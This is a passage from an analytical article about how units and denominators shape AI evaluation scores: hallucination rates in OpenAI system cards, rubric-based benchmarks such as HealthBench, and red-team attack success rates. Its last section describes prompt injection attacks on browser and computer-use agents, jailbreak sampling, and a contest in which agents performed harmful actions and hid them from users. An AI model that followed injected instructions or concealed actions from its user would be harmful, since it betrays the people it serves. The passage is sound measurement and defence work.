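| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.01 |

Compared with o3, gpt-5-thinking had 65% fewer errors when OpenAI counted claims and 78% fewer when it counted responses. By the same two counts, gpt-5-main had 26% and 44% fewer errors than GPT-4o.

Counting faulty responses instead of incorrect claims would normally make the reduction look smaller rather than larger, because a response with several errors is still faulty after one is removed. If errors were independent, the claim counts in the table would imply that about 70% of o3's responses and 29% of gpt-5-thinking's contain at least one incorrect claim, a reduction of 58%, compared with 65% for claims.

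The published response figures are far lower than 70% and 29% because OpenAI also changed what counts as an error. The claim-level rate includes minor and major errors, while the response-level rate includes only major ones. The concentration of errors in a few responses is unlikely to explain the gap by itself. If every incorrect claim were a major error, all of gpt-5-thinking's incorrect claims would have to fall in 4.8% of its responses, with about seven in each, but its average response has only about 7.5 claims.

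The larger reduction at the response level therefore has at least two possible explanations. The new model may have reduced major errors more than minor ones, or its major errors may be concentrated in fewer responses. OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations by publishing the share of claims with a major error, or the share of responses with any error.

Response length matters too, particularly for gpt-5-main, which made about 6.5 claims per response to GPT-4o's 7.8. Its rate of incorrect claims was 26% lower than GPT-4o's, but its number of incorrect claims per response was 38% lower because it also made fewer claims. Its responses also contained 13% fewer correct claims.

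All these figures depend on the AI grader. When people independently assessed claims that the grader had extracted, they agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. Even so, disagreement on a quarter of the claims is large compared with an error rate of 4.5%, so the comparison between models is more reliable than the absolute rates. The people checked only verdicts on extracted claims, so their assessments don't show whether the grader extracted the right ones.

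In a separate test on public prompts, including FActScore's, OpenAI had o3 list only the claims from each response that were relevant to the prompt. Another instance of o3, given the original prompt and response, then checked the claims in batches of ten. These steps offer some protection against padding and loss of context. On this test, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, a larger improvement than on ordinary ChatGPT prompts.

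When each answer contains a single fact, claims and answers are the same unit, but the denominator can still change the result. SimpleQA is a test of short factual questions, which a model may decline to answer. Without web access, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, while its predecessor, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly. Wrong answers fell by about 65% as a share of all questions, mostly because gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer more often. As a share of the questions each model attempted, they fell by 29%, from 76% to 54%.

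### Do the two measures move together in later releases?

OpenAI continued to report both measures for later models. The two always moved in the same direction, but the response-level measure, which had improved more than the claim-level measure for GPT-5, came to improve less.

| Comparison | Prompts | Cut in incorrect claims | Cut in faulty responses | A response is faulty if it has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
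| gpt-5-thinking and o3 | Typical ChatGPT use | 65% | 78% | a major error |
| gpt-5-main and GPT-4o | Typical ChatGPT use | 26% | 44% | a major error |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Thinking | Typical ChatGPT use | about 47% | about 34% | a major error |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 | Errors flagged by users | 33% | 18% | any error |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 | Errors flagged by users | 23% | 3% | any error |

The GPT-5.2 row is the least certain. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5.2 Thinking only as on par with or slightly better than its predecessors, and shows the values in charts. The percentages in the table come from the news site AIGazine, which attributes them to that card: 1.5% of claims and 8.8% of responses for GPT-5.1 Thinking, and 0.8% and 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

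OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025), summarised the results more favourably, reporting that responses with errors were 30% less common. That figure is for responses with web search, where the share with errors fell from 8.8% to 6.1%. Without search, the share fell only from 12.7% to 12.0%, a relative reduction of 6%.

Rates from different system cards can't be joined into one series. According to AIGazine, the GPT-5.2 card gives GPT-5 Thinking an error rate of 1.1% for claims and 7.3% for responses. The original card gave 4.5% for claims and 4.8% for responses. The claim rate fell by about three quarters and the response rate rose by about half for what is nominally the same model, so the prompts, the grader or the version of the model must have changed.

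For the next two models, OpenAI used conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that individual claims were 33% less likely to be false and full responses 18% less likely to contain any errors. Both measures now apparently count errors of any severity, so they come closer to differing only in whether claims are scored individually or grouped into responses. The reduction is smaller for responses, as the arithmetic predicts.

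The gap is widest for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes its claims as "23% more likely to be factually correct", which probably means that false claims were 23% rarer. Its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response. If errors are rare, it would need to make about 26% more claims for a 23% cut in errors per claim to become a 3% cut per response (0.77 × 1.26 = 0.97). Each response would then contain about as many false claims as before, and more true ones.

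But errors may be common in conversations chosen because they contained errors. If 98% of GPT-5.4's responses had at least one false claim, a 23% cut in independent errors would reduce that share by only 3% with no change in response length, because nearly every response would still contain an error. This explanation and OpenAI's may both be partly right, and counting the claims in each response would show how much each explanation contributes.

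The choice of prompts may also inflate newer models' scores. In *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on the system card, thezvi points out that testing on cases where earlier models failed should give any new model a small advantage. Some of those failures were probably bad luck that a fresh attempt would avoid.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) covers a faster model and applies both measures to three sets of difficult prompts, again counting any factual error. It reports significant improvements on all three. The press reported the figures for claims. Peters, in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, gives reductions of 52.5% on medical, legal and financial prompts and 37.3% on conversations that users had flagged. A patient or client who acts on a whole answer would also need to know how many answers were free of errors.

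## Rubrics: one overall judgment or many criteria

The items in a factuality score are the claims in each answer, so their number varies between models. A rubric is a list of criteria set in advance for a task, and every model's answer is scored against the same list. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of granularity. A holistic judge gives one overall score. An analytic rubric scores several qualities separately, such as accuracy and clarity. An atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no questions.

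### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses atomic rubrics to score chatbots' answers to health questions. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and gave each one a number of points, positive for something a good answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. An AI judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The score for the answer is

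(points for all the criteria it meets) / (total of the positive points)

and the benchmark averages these scores over all conversations.

Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, print one of the rubrics in full. The user is in labour at a small rural health post without a surgery unit, and asks what to do if there are complications. The rubric has nine positive criteria, worth 75 points in total, and five negative ones worth −10 each. These are seven of the fourteen, in shortened form:

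| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says that staff will arrange an urgent transfer if complications arise | 10 |
| Advises arranging transport to an emergency facility with the staff | 10 |
| Lists serious warning signs | 9 |
| Advises contacting emergency services, a hospital or someone else who can help | 8 |
| Explains what to do if the umbilical cord comes out first | 7 |
| Doesn't advise calling for help and preparing for transfer | −10 |
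| Recommends manoeuvres that a person in labour can't perform alone | −10 |

An answer that meets only the first four criteria earns 37 of 75 points, or 49%. If it also recommends one of the impossible manoeuvres, its score drops to 36%, and other answers can score below zero.

A low percentage doesn't necessarily mean a bad answer. Answers that physicians had written for HealthBench averaged only 37% when Dhole and Agichtein scored them with a small AI judge.

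### When one requirement counts several times

Suppose a rubric for advice on a new medicine has four criteria worth 10 points each. The answer must state the dose, mention interactions with other medicines, recommend a follow-up visit and list three warning signs. Answer A gives the dose and the warning signs. Answer B covers everything except the warning signs. The evaluator then splits the warning-signs criterion into three, one for each sign.

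| Rubric | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| One criterion for all three signs, worth 10 points | 50% | 75% |
| One criterion for each sign, worth 10 points each | 67% | 50% |
| One criterion for each sign, worth 3⅓ points each | 50% | 75% |

The split triples the points that depend on warning signs, from 10 to 30, and puts answer A ahead. Dividing the original 10 points among the three new criteria restores the first result. Even then, an answer that lists two of the three signs earns 6⅔ points, whereas it earned none under the original criterion.

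Criteria can also overlap without anyone having split them. In the labour rubric, advice to arrange a transfer affects three positive criteria and one negative one. An answer with good advice can earn 28 points from the positive criteria, while an answer that never mentions getting help loses 10. That 38-point difference is half the maximum score, although no single criterion is worth more than 10. The physicians may have wanted transfer to matter that much, but that isn't obvious from the points on each criterion.

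Negative criteria add to the effect because the maximum score counts only positive points. If a rubric awards 10 points for advising a transfer and deducts 10 for failing to, a response that gives the advice scores 20 points higher than one that doesn't, but the two criteria add only 10 points to the maximum.

AI-written rubrics can have more serious faults. Dhole and Agichtein had the model Qwen3-14B write rubrics for HealthBench questions, with and without examples of physicians' rubrics for similar questions. The examples made its criteria more like the physicians' but also more repetitive, raising the share of criterion pairs that were too similar from 12.6% to 17.0%.

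When the model wrote rubrics without examples, it sometimes deducted points for good behaviour. Its rubric for the labour question does so for five behaviours, such as not downplaying the urgency. If a judge applies that rubric literally, an answer that does everything right earns 17 points and loses 17, for a score of zero. Errors like this may explain why the physicians' answers averaged 37% under the physicians' rubrics but −3.5% under those the model wrote without examples.

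Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), which Shen and colleagues introduced in 2026, tries to make criteria finer without this kind of repetition. It repeatedly splits broad criteria into narrower ones and removes any that overlap or conflict. It also flags criteria on which a weak model's answers do better than stronger ones. Finally, it reweights the remaining criteria so that related ones don't dominate the total.

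The design effect from the section on standard errors shows roughly how much reweighting might be needed. If the verdicts on three criteria have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 2, so the three carry as much information as 1.5 independent criteria, and halving their points would account for that. But correlated criteria aren't always redundant. A patient needs both the right dose and a warning about overdoses, even if good models usually give both.

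Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, tested RRD's weights while keeping the criteria and the judges' verdicts fixed. They measured accuracy as how often the better of two responses got the higher total score. With one judge, RRD's weights lowered accuracy from 73.2% to 72.2%, and with another they raised it from 73.0% to 73.3%. Reweighting therefore made little difference to which response scored higher. It could still have changed the responses' percentage scores a lot, since this test doesn't measure how far apart the two scores are.

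Another approach is to drop criteria after seeing how models perform on them. *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás et al., 2026) scored 16 models on 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese, using 12,920 criteria written by an AI model. It then removed criteria that every model passed or every model failed, those that the two best models failed and the worst passed, and those on which the verdict changed between identical runs. This eliminated 35% of the criteria and raised the average gap between neighbouring models by 47%, from 2.2 to 3.3 points.

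Most of that increase probably comes from averaging over fewer criteria. *Prosa* reports a pooled average, and a criterion that every model passes adds the same amount to every score. If all the discarded criteria had been like that, removing them would have widened the gaps by 54%, but it would also have increased the standard errors in the same proportion, leaving the ranking no more certain. The filter also used the same 16 models it was meant to separate, so removing criteria that contradicted their ranking was bound to strengthen that ranking.

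### Asking the judge finer questions

A rubric can also change the judge's verdicts. Researchers have tested this by varying how specific the criteria are, how much text the judge reads at once, whether it gives one score or many, and how many criteria it considers per request.

Dhole and Agichtein compared four levels of rubric detail on HealthBench. Judges from the Qwen family scored answers with no rubric, with five general criteria such as accuracy and completeness, with 37 criteria shared across many questions, or with the physicians' criteria for the particular question. A judge was correct if it gave a good answer a higher score than a bad one. The question-specific criteria consistently gave the highest accuracy, and the 37 shared criteria also did better than no rubric. Judges often found that both answers met the coarser criteria, which produced ties.

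However, the test favoured specific criteria. The good answers came from physicians. Dhole and Agichtein produced the bad ones by having a model answer each question while following criteria from other, randomly chosen questions. Such an answer might be accurate and clear but miss what mattered for the question at hand, and a general criterion would be unlikely to detect that.

Ties also affect the results of *Time to REFLECT*. Besides the research reports described earlier, the study tested judges on records of agents' work, pairing each original with a copy that had a reasoning error planted in one step. Each judge scored either the whole record or individual steps. The table shows how often the judge scored the original higher than the copy with the error.

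| Judge | Whole record, no rubric | Single steps, no rubric | Whole record, rubric | Single steps, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.6% | 25.7% | 0.7% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 34.3% | 0.0% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9% | 56.4% | 37.1% | 55.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 55.7% | 24.1% | 55.4% |

Every judge was more accurate when scoring single steps, with or without a rubric. But ties counted as failures, so a judge that always gave both versions the same score would get 0%, while one that preferred a version at random would get about 50%. Qwen3-32B's zeros almost certainly come from ties. Finer scoring can therefore raise accuracy by making ties rarer, even if the judge is no better at recognizing errors. To rule this out, an evaluator would also need to know how often the judge preferred the damaged copy.

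The rubric raised all four judges' accuracy on reports but lowered it, slightly or substantially, when they scored single steps of an agent's work. Accuracy fell most for the smaller judges, perhaps because the rubric required them to give several scores where one had been enough. In this study, dividing the text helped more reliably than dividing the criteria.

### One score or many

The largest differences come from a clinical study, *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (Baek, Hur and Kim, 2026). Four AI models recommended diabetes treatment for 16 invented patients, and the same four then rated the recommendations on seven questions, such as whether the dose was suitable. In one version, the rater scored each question directly from 0 to 100. In the other, it received a rubric for that patient and gave each required element 0, 1 or 2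 points, which a formula converted to the same scale.

Direct scores averaged between 74 and 78 on every question, while scores given element by element with a rubric averaged between 27 and 66. The rubric also separated good and bad work more widely. Half of the recommendations came from models that could consult reference documents, and so should have been better. These recommendations led the others by 10 to 17 points under direct scoring and by 20 to 72 points under the rubric.

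Changing the scoring method reversed the ranking of two models. Gemma-4's recommendations scored higher than Qwen-3.5's on all seven questions under direct scoring, and lower on all seven under the rubric.

These differences don't isolate the effect of granularity, because only the element-by-element raters saw the patient-specific criteria. The largest drop, about 50 points, was on whether the treatment met South Korea's insurance rules. A rater without the rubric may not have known those rules. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that their result combines the effects of the rubric's content and the scoring method. They also didn't compare the AI ratings with clinicians' ratings, so wider gaps don't establish that the element-by-element scores were more accurate.

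*Prosa* comes closer to isolating the effect of the scoring method. In its holistic version, each of three judges read a checklist as guidance but gave a single score from 1 to 10. In the rubric version, each judge gave a yes-or-no verdict on every criterion. Before any filtering, the judges agreed more closely on the ranking when they gave separate verdicts, but the average gap between neighbouring models was 2.2 points on a 100-point scale under both methods. The equal gaps suggest that much of the wider separation in the clinical study came from telling the raters what to look for.

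### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric

An evaluator can send the judge the same criteria one per request or all at once. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared these two methods on criteria for following instructions. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria that the responses met and its accuracy on criteria that they didn't, so guessing scores 50%.

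| Judge | Whole list | One at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, verdict only | 63.4% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4.1, reasons first | 70.4% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, verdict only | 61.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, reasons first | 69.9% | 77.4% |

Judging one criterion at a time added 7 to 12 points. Asking for reasons added about as much, and the two gains were nearly additive. Pan and colleagues suggest that a judge with a long list is more likely to overlook a criterion or let its judgment of one affect its judgment of another.

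The study's selection of test items probably exaggerates the difference. The study began with 20,685 criteria, had four AI judges mark each response against its whole list, and discarded every criterion on which all four agreed, leaving 3,486. The test therefore consists of cases where whole-list judging had already given inconsistent results. For the easier cases, the answer key was also the verdict that the same four judges agreed on when they considered one criterion at a time. If the two methods gave the same verdicts on all the other criteria, a 12-point difference on these 3,486 would be only about two points across all 20,685.

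Rao and Callison-Burch drew their items from seven existing benchmarks without selecting for disagreement. They compared three AI judges with Jev, a cheaper model that returns only probabilities, on nine sets of answers. The judges' accuracy differed significantly from Jev's in 8 of the 27 comparisons when they saw one criterion at a time, and in 7 when they saw the whole rubric. These counts fit the view that the choice between one criterion and the whole rubric matters less on ordinary items, though they don't measure how much each judge's accuracy changed.

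Judging criteria separately took 4.9 times as many requests as judging whole rubrics but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, mainly because the judges reasoned about each criterion either way. A failed request also loses only one verdict rather than a whole rubric's. DeepSeek's judge lost nine verdicts to nine failed requests when it received one criterion at a time, and 24 to five failed requests when it received whole rubrics.

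A judge that sees one criterion alone may lack the context to interpret it, much as an isolated factual claim can lose its meaning. Qian and colleagues tested this by editing correct responses to violate known criteria. The judge had to identify all the violated criteria and no others. Showing the judge each criterion's broader headings improved accuracy in all six tests, by 0.5 to 4.3 points.

However, when the judge first decided which headings might contain a violation and then checked only the criteria under those headings, accuracy fell in all six tests, by up to 7.5 points. If the judge wrongly cleared a heading, it never examined the criteria below it.

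Some faults are also easier to see in the work as a whole. In *Time to REFLECT*, judges that read everything at once were better at detecting an agent's shallow reflection on its own work. A rubric can include a criterion for such faults, but the judge still needs to read the whole text to apply it.

### All criteria, or all the critical ones

Point scoring lets good features make up for dangerous ones. In the labour rubric, an answer that earned all 75 positive points and also recommended an impossible manoeuvre would still score 87%. All-or-nothing scoring would fail that answer, but it would also fail a safe answer that left out a minor detail. A compromise is to require only the critical criteria.

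Roy (2026), in *Beyond Omission*, reports results under several of these rules. The test has 157 practical tasks, such as what to do after a suspected cyber attack, with 743 requirements. A requirement is critical if leaving it out of an otherwise adequate answer would create a serious safety risk, defeat the main purpose, make a key decision impossible or seriously distort the conclusion. By this definition, 348 requirements are critical. An answer passes in full only if it meets every requirement and also passes a check for unsupported content. For tasks written in English, the results were:

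| Model | Average requirement score | Average critical requirement score | Passed unsupported-content check | Tasks passed in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.2% | 98.1% | 100% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 90.5% | 88.8% | 83.4% | 56.1% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 88.0% | 85.9% | 90.4% | 58.6% |

Qwen leads Gemma on the average requirement score but trails it on complete tasks. The reversal amounts to only four tasks, and regrouping the requirements may not have caused it. Qwen failed the unsupported-content check on 26 tasks and Gemma on 15, and the average requirement score doesn't include that check.

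Roy also gave the models the same tasks in Bengali. GPT-6.1 Sol did about equally well in both languages, but the two smaller models did worse in Bengali. The size of the drop depended on the rule:

| Model | Drop in average requirement score | Drop in tasks with all critical requirements met | Drop in tasks passed in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.2 points | 9.0 points | 14.6 points |
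| Gemma 4 12B | 5.9 points | 8.2 points | 13.2 points |

The middle column also requires the answer to pass the unsupported-content check. Its drops are smaller than those for complete tasks partly because there are fewer ways to fail. Tasks with any critical requirements average about 2.5 of them, while tasks overall average 4.7 requirements. A score based on critical requirements therefore depends heavily on how many the evaluator labels as critical. Roy fixed the labels before running any model, so the results could not influence them.

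The wording of a critical criterion matters as much as labeling it critical. Roy's main measure, the share of critical requirements that an answer left out entirely, showed no detectable difference between the languages. Qwen fell short on 67 critical requirements in Bengali and 35 in English, but only five of the additional failures were omissions. In most of the rest, the answer addressed the requirement but got it wrong or covered it incompletely.

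In one task, a user's files suddenly have strange extensions and won't open. The answer should tell the user to disconnect the computer and to leave the files untouched as evidence. Qwen's Bengali answer didn't mention disconnecting the computer, and it recommended removing any virus and restoring the system, which could destroy the evidence. The answer would have passed a criterion that required it only to deal with the affected files.

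## Red-teaming: counting attempts, prompts or scenarios

A rubric fixes in advance how many things a grader will check, but the number of attempts in a red-team test depends on the attackers' patience and budget. Evaluators can therefore calculate the attack success rate per attempt, per prompt or per scenario.

A response is a single output from the model. An attempt is one try at making the model misbehave, and may take one response or a whole conversation. A prompt is a particular wording, which a tester can send many times. A scenario is a situation with a harmful goal, such as getting an email assistant to leak a private message, and a tester can try many prompts in it. A campaign is an attacker's whole effort, in which each attempt may build on earlier ones.

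Suppose a red team tests a model on ten scenarios, with five prompts for each scenario and four responses to each prompt. Twelve responses are harmful, and they come from six prompts in three scenarios.

| Unit | Successes | Total | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 12 | 200 | 6% |
| Prompt | 6 | 50 | 12% |
| Scenario | 3 | 10 | 30% |
| Campaign | 1 | 1 | 100% |

All four rates describe the same 200 responses, grouped by any-success scoring.

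### Success in one response or in any of 392

Huang and colleagues reported that their new attack method succeeded 89% of the time against Meta's Llama 2 13B chat model, compared with 31% for an established method. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the two figures measure different things. Huang and colleagues judged one response to each harmful request for the established method, but for their own they collected 392 responses to each request and judged the one that a scoring model picked as most promising. The 89% is therefore close to the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses was harmful.

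If each response to a request has a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 independent responses have a 98% chance of including at least one harmful response. A fairer comparison would also have given the established method 392 tries.

The newer method might even have done worse than the established one in an equal comparison. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran it on two Llama 2 models, about 20% of single responses were harmful under most settings, below the established method's 31%. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments may have differed in other ways.

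Chu and colleagues compared 17 attack methods on eight models. They gave each method about 50 tries per request but gave the baseline, the unaltered request, only one. The baseline succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B. Chouldechova and colleagues sent that model the same 160 unaltered requests 50 times each, using a setting that made its responses highly varied. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was harmful. In Chu and colleagues' comparison, the best method scored 88% and most scored below 60%.

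The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap between 83% and 88% means little. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the result doesn't indicate how current models would respond to repeated requests, but it does show that many tries can account for most of an attack's apparent success. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that anyone who reports success in any of several tries should also report how often plain requests succeed in the same number of tries.

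Judge errors accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, it has a 98% chance of flagging at least one of 392 harmless responses. Even with one response per request, judge errors can create a false difference between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes more false alarms on one model and misses more harm on the other.

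Researchers also use the names of these measures inconsistently. Chu and colleagues use "Top-1" for the share of requests on which at least one version of an attack works. Another paper uses it for the success rate of the single best version across all requests. If an attack has ten versions and each works on a different ten of 100 requests, the first definition gives 100% and the second gives 10%.

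The second definition also tends to overstate the success rate if the researcher uses the same requests to choose the best version and to measure its success. If 20 versions each have a true success rate of 10%, the luckiest of them will score about 16% on a test of 100 requests. Measuring the chosen version on new requests removes this bias.

### One, ten and a hundred attempts

Many recent tests concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email. The agent may then follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on a benchmark of such attacks run by the security firm Gray Swan, the attacker succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100.

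If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the attacker would succeed 38% of the time within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The reported figures for ten and 100 attempts are lower, most likely because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. All three figures fit a simple model in which each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of scenarios and no attempt succeeds in the other 37%.

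| Attempts | Reported success | Equal odds in every scenario | Two kinds of scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

The fit doesn't prove that 37% of the scenarios are secure or that the other 63% are equally vulnerable. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeded in the first group, the results after 100 attempts would look almost the same.

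Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a Gray Swan benchmark with the same three attempt counts and 19 scenarios. If Opus 4.5 was tested on those 19 scenarios, its 63% has a standard error of about 11 points as an estimate for other scenarios of this kind. According to the card, Gray Swan selected attacks that had worked on several models, so the single-attempt rate is the success rate of a strong attack. An average attack would probably succeed less often.

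By May 2026, Anthropic considered this benchmark too easy to distinguish its latest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, uses a newer one with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks.

| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, if all had equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

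Rounding could explain most of the gap between the last two columns for Opus 5, since a true single-attempt rate of 0.15% would give 2.2% after 15 attempts. It can't explain the gap for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was probably much more vulnerable in some scenarios than in others.

The size of Opus 5's advantage depends on the number of attempts and on whether the comparison uses percentage points or ratios. Sol was about 15 times as vulnerable as Opus 5 to a single attempt and ten times as vulnerable to 15 attempts, but the gap grew from 2.9 to 18 percentage points.

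Anthropic also compares Sol's rate after one attempt, 3.1%, with Opus 5's rate after 15 attempts, 2.0%. The conclusion that Opus 5 is more robust still follows, because its rate was lower even though attackers had more attempts. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, the mismatch favoured the method that won. Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards and other companies' models through their public services, which may include safeguards.

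The attack success rates within ten or 15 attempts, 33.6% for Opus 4.5 and 2.0% for Opus 5, come from different benchmarks with different attacks, so they do not show that attack success fell from one model to the other.

### Attempts and scenarios side by side

Anthropic reports both units for the same attacks in its test of agents that use a web browser. Professional red-teamers developed attacks in 129 scenarios, and each model faced ten attempts per scenario. The results below are for models that reason before acting, without added safeguards. The rates for the first four models come from the Opus 4.8 card and those for the last two from the Opus 5 card. The last column is the first divided by the second.

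| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success | Success rate within those scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7% | 76.0% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.0% | 78.3% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 62.8% | 50% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.9% | 14.0% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | 8.5% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.9% | 7.0% | 13% |

Sonnet 4.6 is more vulnerable than Opus 4.7 by attempts and slightly less vulnerable by scenarios. The scenario rates differ by only three scenarios out of 129, so by that measure the two models are about equal. The gap in attempts is larger because attacks on Sonnet 4.6 worked more often in the scenarios where they worked at all. (The red-teamers had developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, which may make that model look worse than the others.)

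Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 differ in the same way. Attackers succeeded in 11 scenarios against Opus 5 and 9 against Sonnet 5, but four times as many attempts succeeded against Opus 5. Once attackers found a weak spot, they could exploit it 43% of the time in Opus 5 and 13% of the time in Sonnet 5.

Attempts in the same scenario were strongly correlated. For Opus 4.8, the two rates correspond to an intraclass correlation of about 0.5 in the beta-binomial model. This correlation raises the standard error of the 31.5% figure, which is based on 1,290 attempts, from 1.3 percentage points to about 3.

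Safeguards also look more effective when results are counted by attempt rather than by scenario. For Sonnet 4.6, they reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 50.7% to 23.6%, a 53% drop, and the share of scenarios breached from 76.0% to 46.5%, a 39% drop. The drop is smaller for scenarios because a scenario still counts as breached when a safeguard blocks only half of its successful attempts.

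In a test with 40 coding scenarios and 200 attempts at each, Opus 4.8 looks three times as vulnerable as Opus 4.7 if attempts are counted, but about equally vulnerable if scenarios are counted. The attacker succeeded in 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 2.34% against Opus 4.7, and got through at least once in 23 and 24 scenarios respectively. In those scenarios, about one attempt in eight worked against Opus 4.8 and one in 26 against Opus 4.7. At either rate, 200 attempts are usually enough for at least one success.

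The Opus 4.8 card labels the 7.03% as the success rate for "1 attempt", but Anthropic's card for Opus 5 describes the same figure as the share of all attempts that succeeded. It can't be the share of the 40 scenarios in which the first attempt succeeded, because that share would have to be a multiple of 2.5%. The two rates may differ because the attacker in this test refines its approach as it goes, so its first attempt may be weaker than its average one.

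When there are very few scenarios, the attempt rate and the scenario rate can move in opposite directions. A test of agents that operate a computer through its screen and mouse has 14 scenarios, again with 200 attempts at each. Safeguards cut successful attempts against Opus 4.8 from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the number of breached scenarios rose from seven to eight. Anthropic traces the rise to one scenario in which no attempt succeeded without safeguards and one succeeded with them. The increase is almost certainly due to chance, but it adds seven percentage points to the scenario rate.

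VentureBeat reported similar screen-and-mouse results for the earlier Opus 4.6, where the success rate rose from 17.8% after one attempt to 78.6% after 200. If that test also used 14 scenarios, 78.6% is 11 of them, with a 95% Wilson interval of 52% to 92%.

For Opus 5, attackers succeeded in 0.54% of attempts across the 14 scenarios in this test, but all of the successes came from a single scenario. About 15 of the 200 attempts at that scenario succeeded, or one in 13, which is far above the overall average. All 2,600 attempts at the other 13 scenarios failed.

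Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) describes the model's prompt-injection results as similar to or better than Opus 5's on every evaluation it reports. However, whether two models count as similar can depend on the unit of scoring, as the browser results for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 show.

### Attacks that the model never meets

An agent can seem resistant to attacks because it never reaches them. Suppose testers plant 100 malicious instructions on web pages, and a poor agent finds only 40 of them and obeys 10. Its attack success rate is 10% of the attacks planted but 25% of those it encountered. The first rate counts the 60 instructions the agent never found as if it had resisted them.

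When Anthropic published browser results for Opus 4.5, it divided successful attacks by the number of attacks the model encountered. An adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment and succeeded in 8.0% of the attempts the model encountered, or 1.4% with improved safeguards. These are rates per attempt, so the share of environments breached at least once could have been much higher. For the later tests of Opus 5, Anthropic chose environments in which the model always encounters the attack, so the number of attempts made equals the number encountered.

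### Contests in which few attempts succeed and every model fails

Public contests produce very low success rates per attempt. According to Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised*, 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and participants breached every model.

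These results are consistent because each model faced so many attempts. If participants spread their attempts evenly, each model received about 21,000, so even a 0.5% success rate means about 100 successful attacks. When the unit is the model, the success rate is 13 out of 13, which hides the differences in robustness that the rates per attempt show. But a reader who saw only Opus 4.5's 0.5% might not realise that determined people had broken it many times.

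A contest's rules also affect its success rate. In this one, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent both performed the harmful action and hid it from the user. An agent that performed the action but told the user about it counted as having resisted. The share of attempts that caused a harmful action could therefore be higher than 3.2%.

The one-week contest that Anthropic and Gray Swan ran for the Opus 4.8 card had a different restriction: each participant could submit at most one successful attack per scenario on each model. The success rate covered all attempts, so a participant who failed 19 times and then found an attack that always worked would record one success in 20, or 5%. The rate in such a contest reflects how long people search before they succeed, and it may greatly understate how often the finished attack works.

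Opus 4.5 therefore has several published attack success rates, from 0.5% to 63%:

| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | Denominator | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's public contest | Attempts | 0.5% |
| Anthropic's browser test, improved safeguards | Attempts encountered | 1.4% |
| Gray Swan's benchmark | Single attempts | 4.7% |
| Anthropic's browser test, no safeguards | Attempts encountered | 8.0% |
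| Gray Swan's benchmark | Sets of ten attempts | 33.6% |
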